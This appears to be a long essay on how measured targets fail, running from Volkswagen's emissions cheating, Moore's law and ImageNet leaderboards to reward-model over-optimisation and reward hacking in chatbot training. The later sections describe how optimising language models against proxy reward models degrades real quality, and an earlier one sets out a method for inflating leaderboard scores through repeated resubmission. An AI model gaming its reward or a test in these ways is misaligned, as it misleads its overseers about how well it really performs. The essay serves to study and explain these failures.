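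The cars had passed official tests for years when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the excess. American regulators made the case public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

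Car makers could also get flattering results legally. The European test for fuel use and carbon dioxide lasted about 20 minutes, at an average of 33 kilometres an hour, in a warm laboratory. Manufacturers could choose the lightest version of a car, pump up the tyres and use every tolerance in the rules. The International Council on Clean Transportation compared official figures with fuel records for about a million cars, taken from drivers' logs, leasing companies and fuel cards. Real consumption was about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it by 2015.

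Over the same years the official carbon dioxide average for new European cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120, a cut of nearly 30%. Adding the measured gap between official and on-road emissions gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a cut of only 8%. The size of the gap in either year is uncertain because drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, but its growth is better established because the same kinds of drivers supplied data throughout. The gap grew especially fast after the European Union adopted binding carbon dioxide limits for new cars in 2009, as one would expect if manufacturers were putting more effort into the test.

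### Moore's law as a timetable

Targets have also worked well for decades. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, taking the number from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years from there would give 2.4 billion by 2011, and Intel's largest server chip that year had 2.6 billion.

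By then the industry had long treated the forecast as a plan. American chipmakers began publishing a shared roadmap in the early 1990s, and European, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies joined later in the decade. Engineers listed what each generation of chips would require, up to 15 years ahead, down to line widths and the purity of materials. They coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it, which gave researchers and their funders a list of problems to work on.

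Suppliers needed a published date because no company made everything. A new generation of chips required new lenses, light sources, chemicals and inspection machines, all at about the same time. A lens maker that spent $500 million to be ready in 2001 would earn nothing from it until 2004 if the chemicals arrived three years late. With a published date, each supplier could invest expecting the others to be ready too.

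The sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of loop in 1948 with the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Donald MacKenzie, who studied the history of computing, applied the idea to Moore's law. Chipmakers invested heavily to keep up with the curve because they expected their rivals to do so, and their investment kept the curve going. Harro van Lente, one of the founders of the sociology of expectations, argued more generally that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Once enough companies expect a technology by a certain date, a manager who plans for a later date has to explain why.

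Belief wouldn't have been enough if physics had forbidden smaller transistors or customers hadn't paid for them. Each doubling also became more expensive. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Meeting the target also gave customers less of what they wanted, because clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s and doubling the transistors no longer made ordinary programs run much faster. Names such as "14 nanometres" had once described the size of a real feature but became marketing labels. In 2015 Intel acknowledged that its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years.

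### Why some targets held up

Moore's law differed from the failures largely because it was harder to fake. A Texarkana contractor could raise a score by reading out the answers. A chipmaker could give a process a flattering name, but if a chip lacked the two billion transistors it was sold as having, the customer's software would not run, so the easiest way to hit the target was usually to do the work.

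Honest results can still mislead when the measure is only loosely related to the goal. The blend of algorithms that won the Netflix Prize did predict ratings better, and chips in the late 2000s did gain transistors. The relationship between measure and goal can also change over time. M3 was a reasonable guide to spending while banks paid fixed interest on deposits, but not once they began to compete. Targets therefore need review even if nobody is gaming them, and SPEC planned a new suite every three years for this reason.

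Independent checking is the condition that organisations can most easily add later, and its record is mixed. An outside evaluator caught the Texarkana contractors, but government inspectors passed Volkswagen's cars for years. Those inspectors were independent of the company, but Volkswagen knew exactly what they would do. It could not prepare in the same way for a university team on a Californian motorway. DARPA's speech contests had avoided this problem by keeping the test recordings hidden.

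These cases are famous because they went unusually well or badly, so they can't show how often measured targets fail. They do suggest that a checker who can vary the test is more useful than one who repeats it precisely. European regulators drew that conclusion about diesel exhaust, and since 2017 they have required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads, where traffic, hills and weather differ from one drive to the next.

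## 2012 to 2021: ImageNet and the turn to scale

### A contest to label photographs

Neural networks came back into favour through a contest far larger than any built on handwritten digits. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues gathered millions of photographs from the web into a database, ImageNet, sorted them by noun, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site to check the labels. Koch and Peterson note that the site let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which researchers have since said they regret. In 2010 the group began a yearly competition on part of the database, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. It was modelled on an earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and about 20,000 images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

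Each photograph had one official label, and an entry could give five guesses for it. The organisers counted an error only if none of the five matched. This allowed for photographs that show several things, but not perfectly. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog on a street. The guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier" are all plausible, but they count as an error if the official label is another breed. The organisers kept the test labels secret, as NIST had done with its speech recordings.

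The best entry of 2010 got 28.2% of the photographs wrong. Most computer vision researchers then believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, choosing which edges and textures the program should look for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that learned what to look for from the photographs themselves. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives these error rates:

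| System | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images | 15.3% |
| Best rival entry | 26.2% |

The margin of nearly 11 points therefore came partly from extra data and from averaging several networks. But a single network trained only on the contest's photographs was still 8 points ahead. The test was too large for luck to explain the lead. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rates, which were 16.0% to 16.8% for the five-network entry and 25.7% to 26.7% for the best rival.

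At about the same time, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that the conference turned it down because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Reviewers found it much harder to dismiss a ten-point lead on hidden labels. By 2014 all the top contestants relied heavily on networks of AlexNet's type, and the winning error rate had fallen to 6.7%.

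### From 10,000 parameters to 60 million

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of numbers covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. The program slides each filter across the photograph, multiplies its numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. The total is high wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Four more layers of filters detect patterns in the previous layer's output, and three final layers combine the results into a score for each category. The program learns the numbers in the filters, called parameters, from the photographs. They start out random, and after each batch of photographs the program adjusts each one in the direction that reduces the error.

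LeCun had built a network with the same basic design in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Koch and Peterson give it three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, compared with AlexNet's eight layers and 60 million parameters. Graphics chips made it practical to train a network that much larger. Chipmakers had designed them for video games, which apply the same arithmetic to many pixels at once, as a network does when it slides filters over a photograph. Andrew Ng and his students had shown in the late 2000s that such chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. Krizhevsky split AlexNet across two gaming cards because it didn't fit in the memory of one, and trained it in five to six days.

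AlexNet's engineering mattered more than Koch and Peterson suggest when they conclude that its key innovation was the ability to train on graphics chips and that its design had little theoretical novelty. The team used a simpler rule for when a unit switches on, which made a small trial network learn six times faster. They also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step, and cropped and mirrored the photographs to create more examples. Without these last two measures the network memorised its training data. The parameter count alone does not explain the result. Each layer of filters held at most 1% of the parameters, but removing one of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about 2 percentage points.

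Even so, the paper reported that its results had improved as the network grew and trained for longer, and the team expected further gains simply from waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Like the Netflix Prize, the contest scored entries on accuracy and ignored their cost. Averaging five networks instead of using one lowered the error rate by 1.8 percentage points but took roughly five times the computing.

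Suppose that every tenfold rise in spending removes a fifth of a system's errors. A laboratory that has spent $1 million to reach 10% error can spend $10 million to reach 8%, then $100 million to reach 6.4%. Each step sets a record. The first improvement costs about $4.5 million per percentage point and the second about $56 million, but a table of error rates doesn't show this difference. If the score were points gained per dollar, the laboratory would have stopped at $1 million and looked for a better method.

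Competitors turned to larger systems. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Chinese company Baidu built a supercomputer dedicated to deep learning for its own entry, and used it to train larger networks on higher-resolution images. The supply of labelled photographs soon limited further progress. Google researchers had shown in 2013 that a network could learn useful things about language by predicting words in ordinary text, which needs no labels. In 2017 another Google group introduced the transformer, a design that was easier to enlarge. OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

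Accuracy scores alone can't have caused the race for size, because the field had used them since the 1980s without one. Large networks were then too slow and unreliable to train. Researchers in the 1990s also published learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. According to Koch and Peterson, tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these curves. Once hardware made large networks worthwhile, the usual practice of judging success by accuracy alone gave researchers no reason to use less data or computing power.

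Companies also preferred size because it was predictable. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing might bring smaller and smaller gains, "but at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, while nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. François Chollet, then at Google, said the cost of training runs had risen from $1 million to $100 million, for models that were perhaps twice as good.

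### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces variety. They interviewed 45 people, including government officials, company researchers and critics of deep learning. They also searched about 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, for keywords from five approaches to AI. They then used a statistical program to find when the rate of publication on each approach shifted.

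Research on neural networks grew sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet's win. Work on other approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed roughly level, so its share of the growing field shrank.

These counts are good evidence of when the change came and how one-sided it was, but weak evidence of why it happened. The 2012 benchmark victory also demonstrated the value of cheap graphics chips and a dataset of unprecedented size, so a jump in 2013 fits all three explanations. Money arrived at the same time. Google hired Hinton and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013, and Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. We can't isolate the effect of leaderboards by comparison, because no other AI field had the chips and the money without them. Keyword counts also miss some papers, since an author who uses an established method may not mention it in the abstract. The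 interviews are better evidence of people's motives, but the interviewees already knew the outcome, which may have affected their recollections.

Koch and Peterson themselves give several causes. They observe that rival methods could not exploit graphics chips or huge datasets as fully as neural networks could, which suggests that neural networks would have pulled ahead under any evaluation that gave much weight to accuracy. The case for blaming benchmarks is stronger for what happened afterwards, because the results tables did not show whether a method was easier to explain or needed less data.

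The choice of datasets narrowed too. In 2021 Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster used data from the website Papers With Code to examine which datasets researchers chose between 2015 and 2020. Most research communities concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, often borrowed from other tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions, mostly elite universities and companies, accounted for more than half of all uses. Benchmarks require some concentration, because systems tested on different data can't be compared, as Highleyman's contemporaries found. But concentration also gives a few institutions a lot of influence over what everyone else works on, and it spreads the quirks of a popular dataset through the field. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of dog, for example, so telling dogs apart made up over a tenth of the score used to measure progress in computer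 vision.

Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli made the related argument in 2020 that such measures carry social and political values as well as scientific ones. They argued that researchers could not call deep learning the better approach without first deciding what to judge it by. Judging by accuracy on very large datasets favours whoever has the data and the computers, and ignores privacy and energy use. Accuracy rankings alone therefore can't settle which approach is better, though this doesn't show that the field chose wrongly. A hospital, for example, may well want the most accurate tumour detector whatever it cost to train.

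In 2021, Deborah Raji and colleagues objected to treating certain benchmarks as tests of *general* ability. They compared this to a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms contain odd assortments of objects, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argued that ImageNet is likewise a collection of particular photographs labeled with particular nouns, and that a high score on it doesn't measure vision in general. This is the problem of construct validity again, and a larger dataset doesn't solve it.

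### How far a reused test set can mislead

Statisticians worried that benchmark scores might be inflated, because thousands of teams were tuning their models on the same few benchmarks year after year. A held-out test set is only sure to give an unbiased score the first time it is used.

Take a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and suppose that researchers fix 1,000 models in advance, before anyone sees a score. For a single model, the chance that its test score differs from its true accuracy by more than e is at most 2 × exp(−2e²n), where n is the number of questions. The chance that this happens to at least one of k models can't be more than k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, therefore start from this bound:

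chance that any score is off by more than e ≤ 2k × exp(−2e²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for e gives:

e = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, ln(40,000) is about 10.6 and e is about 0.023, so with 95% confidence, all thousand scores are within about 2.3 points of their true values. Because e depends on k only through a logarithm, testing a million models would raise it only to about 3 points.

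The calculation no longer holds if each model depends on the scores of earlier ones. A developer who knows nothing about the subject could submit random answers, which would score about 50%. The developer could then divide the questions into 1,000 blocks of ten, reverse the answers in one block, resubmit, keep the change only if the score went up, and repeat this for each block. On average, the better version of a block would have about 6.2 right answers by chance, so after about 1,000 submissions the score would be about 62%. On new questions, the developer would still score 50%.

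Each block contains n/k questions, and the luck in a block, as a share of its questions, is proportional to 1/√(n/k). The false gain is therefore proportional to:

√(k / n)

For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, the formula gives √0.1, or 0.32, which is the worst case of about 30 points. The formula leaves out a constant factor, which is about 0.4 for the block method and brings the gain down to the 12 points. A cleverer developer can get much closer to 30 by reversing overlapping sets of answers, as in the puzzle of finding counterfeit coins with the fewest weighings. One known scheme for that puzzle would identify 5,120 of the answers from about 1,000 exact scores. If the developer then guessed the rest and got half of them right, the score would be 76%.

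### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy was the Ladder, a leaderboard that gives developers less information. It stores each team's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise, it publishes the old score again.

If the step is one point and the best score so far is 70%, submissions scoring 69.1% and 70.6% both get the reply "70%", and one scoring 71.4% gets "71%". The block method now fails, because reversing ten answers out of 10,000 changes the score by at most a tenth of a point, and the developer never learns whether it rose or fell.

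Blum and Hardt prove the general case by counting the models a team could ever submit. With a one-point step, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes, and between rises the team learns only that it has not improved. This limits the number of different score histories the team could see, and therefore the number of models its strategy could produce. Blum and Hardt then apply the bound for models fixed in advance to all of these possible models. The resulting worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n. It is about 9 points instead of 32 for 1,000 submissions, and about 11 for a million. These figures omit constants that make the real guarantee looser. No leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n), which is between 2 and 3 points here.

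However, a team gets no credit for a real improvement smaller than the step. The simplest version also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and people do open extra ones. In June 2015 the ImageNet organisers announced that Baidu's team had used about 30 accounts to test its models roughly 200 times in six months, although the rules allowed only two tests a week. They barred the team for a year.

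Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an artificial attack and on submissions to a real Kaggle contest. The Ladder resisted the attack far better than the ordinary leaderboard. On the real submissions, the two leaderboards hardly differed because the contestants had done little overfitting.

### What happened when researchers checked

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new ImageNet test set, following the original recipe as closely as they could, and reran existing models on it. Accuracy with a single guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones, by at least as much. This suggests that the drop didn't come from developers fitting their models to the old test, which should have made part of their gains disappear on the new one.

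Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder photographs. They also built a version of the new test using photographs on which labellers agreed more often. When an answer counted as correct if any of five guesses was right, 13 of the leading models scored within about a point of their old results on this version, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. A modest change in how people choose photographs can therefore change scores considerably while barely affecting the ranking.

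Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same overfitting on Kaggle, which splits its test data between a public leaderboard and a hidden final ranking, as Netflix did. In 2019 they reported that the public and final results agreed well across more than a hundred competitions, with little sign of substantial overfitting. Kaggle's entrants had good reason to avoid it, since the hidden data decided who won the money. Academic researchers had no such incentive on ImageNet, so the result of Recht and colleagues is more surprising.

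Part of the explanation is that models resemble each other. As in Miller's question-by-question comparisons, the gap between two models is less noisy when they tend to get the same questions right. A thousand variations on the same design therefore offer far fewer chances for one to win by luck than a thousand unrelated models would. Researchers are also trying to recognise photographs, unlike the developer with the blocks, and they behave a little like the Ladder without meaning to, because they build on results that clearly beat the record and ignore the rest.

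### A dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible

A remade ImageNet test still has the same categories and kind of photograph. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested whether a very different dataset would have led the field to the same designs. Its dataset has the same number of categories as ImageNet, 1,000, with 1,000 examples in each, but differs in nearly everything else. The categories are nouns unrelated to ImageNet's. A program picked the images from a huge web collection by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

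They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet to vision transformers, with an equal tuning budget for each. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy was about 40%, compared with 57% on ImageNet, and the best design's was about 60%, compared with 85%. On both datasets, the best design's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's.

Wrong labels can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. If a fifth of a test's labels are wrong at random, a model that gets 80% of the answers right will score about 64%, and one that gets 70% right will score about 56%. The gap shrinks, but the better model stays ahead as long as the wrong labels affect both models equally. ImageNet's careful label checking may therefore have mattered less to its role as a contest than its makers thought.

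Salaudeen and Hardt chose their nine designs partly because they are widely available in software libraries. Those are the designs that people found useful beyond ImageNet, and one that worked only on ImageNet would probably have fallen out of use before 2024. The experiment also can't test designs that researchers abandoned because they scored badly on ImageNet. It shows that a different contest would have picked the same winners from these nine, but not that it would have led researchers to develop them.

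Other comparisons are less reassuring. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet? (2021)* describes an experiment with 500 randomly generated convolutional designs, trained from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects but tended to do badly on one of power lines. Random designs are a harsher test than nine famous ones, and ImageNot kept ImageNet's size and number of categories, which many practical datasets lack.

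Even where the order holds, the gains can be tiny. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) reports that, among designs from about 2014 onwards, each extra point on ImageNet went with less than a twentieth of a point on most of the practical datasets it examined. The exceptions were wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with about a tenth of a point, and microscope images of human proteins, with nearly a third. At the rate for most of these datasets, a team that gains 5 points on ImageNet might gain less than a quarter of a point on its own task.

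ImageNet's rankings also became less informative near the top. About a fifth of its images have more than one plausible label, according to research that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the test images to allow for this. Among the weaker half of the models, each additional point on the old labels went with about 0.86 of a point on the new ones. Among the stronger half, the relationship was weaker, and several models matched the new labels better than ImageNet's own labels did. Further gains on the old labels at that stage might only have meant that a model had learned to repeat the dataset's mistakes.

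### Rankings as the main product

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from these results that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, not by measuring what the models can do. He thinks that researchers broke the statistical rules for using a test set, by publishing it and reusing it without limit, and avoided the consequences "mostly by sheer luck". The evidence supports him for large differences between image models trained on the same data. It supports him less for models with similar scores, small specialised datasets and the last few points before saturation. The objection of Raji and colleagues also still applies, because a reliable ranking of nine models does not show whether the top one can see well enough to drive a car.

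The conclusion depends on contestants training on the same data, which stopped being true after ImageNet. ImageNet contestants all used the same 1.2 million photographs, so a higher score pointed to a better method. Language models train on vast collections of web text that outsiders usually can't inspect, and one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares them to two students, one who is better and one who is better prepared for the exam. A ranking may then reflect preparation, even if no test questions leaked.

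Benchmarks for language models also tend to combine many tasks, which makes the ranking of models less stable. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A comes first, first and second, and model B comes second, second and first, so A leads. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but beat A on the third. A's places become first, first and fourth, while B's stay the same, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this sort can reorder the leaders.

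He called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which reports that he considers them broken but fixable. To correct for unequal preparation, he proposes giving every model the same extra training on material for the task just before the test. Models already trained heavily on such material gain little from this, while others gain more, so the remaining differences should reflect the models themselves. Outsiders can do this with any model whose parameters are public, but for a closed commercial model they need help from the developer, who may prefer to keep the current ranking.

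## 2018 to 2026: the mathematics of optimising an imperfect measure

### Four ways for a measure to fail

People use "Goodhart's law" to describe both the contractors in Texarkana leaking test answers and the link between M3 and spending breaking without anyone cheating. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant tried to separate the mechanisms behind the phrase. In their simplest model, someone can't observe their goal, so they keep only the options that score above some threshold on a measure they can observe. They describe four ways for the link between measure and goal to break: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

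To illustrate all four, suppose a company wants its turbines to produce as much electricity as possible and ranks potential sites by a year of wind-speed readings.

The regressional effect comes from noise in the measure. The site with the highest readings is probably a windy place that also had a windy year, so it will produce less than the readings suggest. The company should still build there, because the site still has the highest expected output, but the company should lower its forecast. A second year of readings would give a fair estimate, since the luck in the two years is independent.

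In the extremal case, a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Turbines also shut down in very high winds to prevent damage, so the windiest site might produce little power. The company does better with a site that has high readings still within the range where readings have predicted output.

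The causal effect arises when the company's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Turbines slow the wind, so readings from an empty plain overstate the wind that the last of a hundred turbines will get. The company could detect this by building a few turbines and measuring again.

The adversarial effect requires a second party with a different goal. If the company pays more for windy land, a landowner may put the instrument on the one exposed ridge. To guard against this, the company can keep its measuring times and places secret, or take the readings itself. Volkswagen's test-detecting software is another example of the effect. Manheim, replying to the online critique *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, agreed that this variant is less clear than the others and needs more work.

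*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional effect as the easiest to correct, because Bayes's rule gives the size of the adjustment. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose 1,000 candidate models differ in true ability, and a test adds an independent error to each, so that score = true value + error. Both parts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who sees only the score has no reason to expect more of it to come from one part than from the other, because the two have the same distribution. Their expected values must therefore be equal, and since they add up to the score, the expected true value is half the score. For normal distributions with other variances, the rule is:

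expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

With an error variance of only 0.25, the expected true value would be 80% of the score.

The scores of the 1,000 candidates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6. Its true value is about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is luck. Selecting by true value instead would have produced a candidate with a true value of 3.24.

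Choosing the candidate with the top score is still the right decision. With a million candidates, the winner would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. Both the overestimate and the true value grow as the number of candidates increases.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns.

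If the true values are still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, the variance of the error is 0.75, slightly less than before. A candidate can score above 10 by having a true value and an error that are both above 5, but only about one in 400 million does. One in 1,000 has an error above 10. Nearly every candidate that scores above 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

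| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the true value rises at first as selection gets harder, then falls back towards zero, the average of all candidates, so extreme selection ends up no better than picking at random. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give this effect the name in their title and prove that it happens whenever the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, harder selection raises the true value without limit.

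The outcome depends on whether the errors or the true values have the heavier tail. If both had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument would still apply, and on average half of any score would reflect true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined how well a measure still tracks the goal among the top scorers. With normal errors, the correlation fades very slowly. With power-law errors (a heavy-tailed type) and a goal that can't exceed some maximum, it turns negative, so that among the leaders a higher score goes with a worse result. They call a measure that has become useless "weak" Goodhart and one that has become harmful "strong" Goodhart. They also suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be:

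smallest safe share of candidates = √(1/ρ² − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal across all candidates. If ρ is 0.9, one should keep nearly half of the candidates. If ρ is 0.99, one can keep as few as 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a ρ of 0.99995.

This limit is too pessimistic for some distributions. In one of their examples, the goal also had a heavy tail, though lighter than the error's. The formula put the limit at the top one in 256, but the harm began only at around one in four million.

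El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more concrete example by simulating a recommendation program. The simulated user's taste drifts towards whatever the program has shown, and the test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, test scores and true scores still had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. They don't regard this simple example as compelling evidence about real systems.

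Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. Without that assumption, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero for every option but have the heaviest tails for the worst options. Selecting more strongly on the measure then makes the expected result worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

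### The gold model and its proxies

Chatbot developers optimise an imperfect measure directly. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and optimise the chatbot for a high score from that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this affects the real quality of answers, using models of the GPT-3 generation.

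Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the training program changes the chatbot itself so that it writes answers the proxy scores highly. To track how far either method had moved the chatbot from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

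KL = sum over all answers of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the probability that the optimised system gives an answer, and Q is the probability that the original system gives it. If the two systems behave identically, the KL divergence is zero. If the original gives a certain answer 10% of the time and the optimised system always gives it, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

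Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

In the first formula, α is how fast quality rises at the start and β is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The curve's slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a chatbot much further from the original, because each step starts from a version that earlier steps have already changed.

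The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

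Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because with such noise a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Either the noise follows some other distribution or another effect is involved, and Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length, and the chatbot may then write answers far longer than any in the data. They thought their models were too weak to produce the adversarial effect, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

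### Later tests of the curves

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model's. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

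Many developers try to prevent over-optimisation by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the score. In the 2022 experiment, this was equivalent to stopping optimisation early, because it didn't improve quality at a given distance from the original model.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. With the errors from the table, which exceed x with probability 1/x³, a chatbot could keep its original behaviour 99% of the time and give answers with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average score would rise by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gave answers with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the gain would be the same and the divergence would fall to about 0.002. Choosing even rarer and larger errors can bring the penalty as close to zero as one likes for the same gain in score, without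 improving the answers.

They examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Their theorems imply that light-tailed errors independent of quality shouldn't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. They think the decline occurs because errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre answers, even though no error has a heavy tail. A developer therefore can't be sure a proxy is safe just because its scores look normal.

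The 2022 experiment gave no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. A developer can at most find the best of those answers, and the best of N normal draws grows only as √(2 ln N). Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so the ceiling rises by 41%. A developer with more data can allow a larger KL divergence, but only in proportion to ln M.

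They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, but results from larger proxies favoured the square root. The gold standard was a model both here and in the 2022 experiment, so neither accounts for how people's judgments differ from what they really want.

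### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of a proxy that is safe to optimise as hard as possible. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

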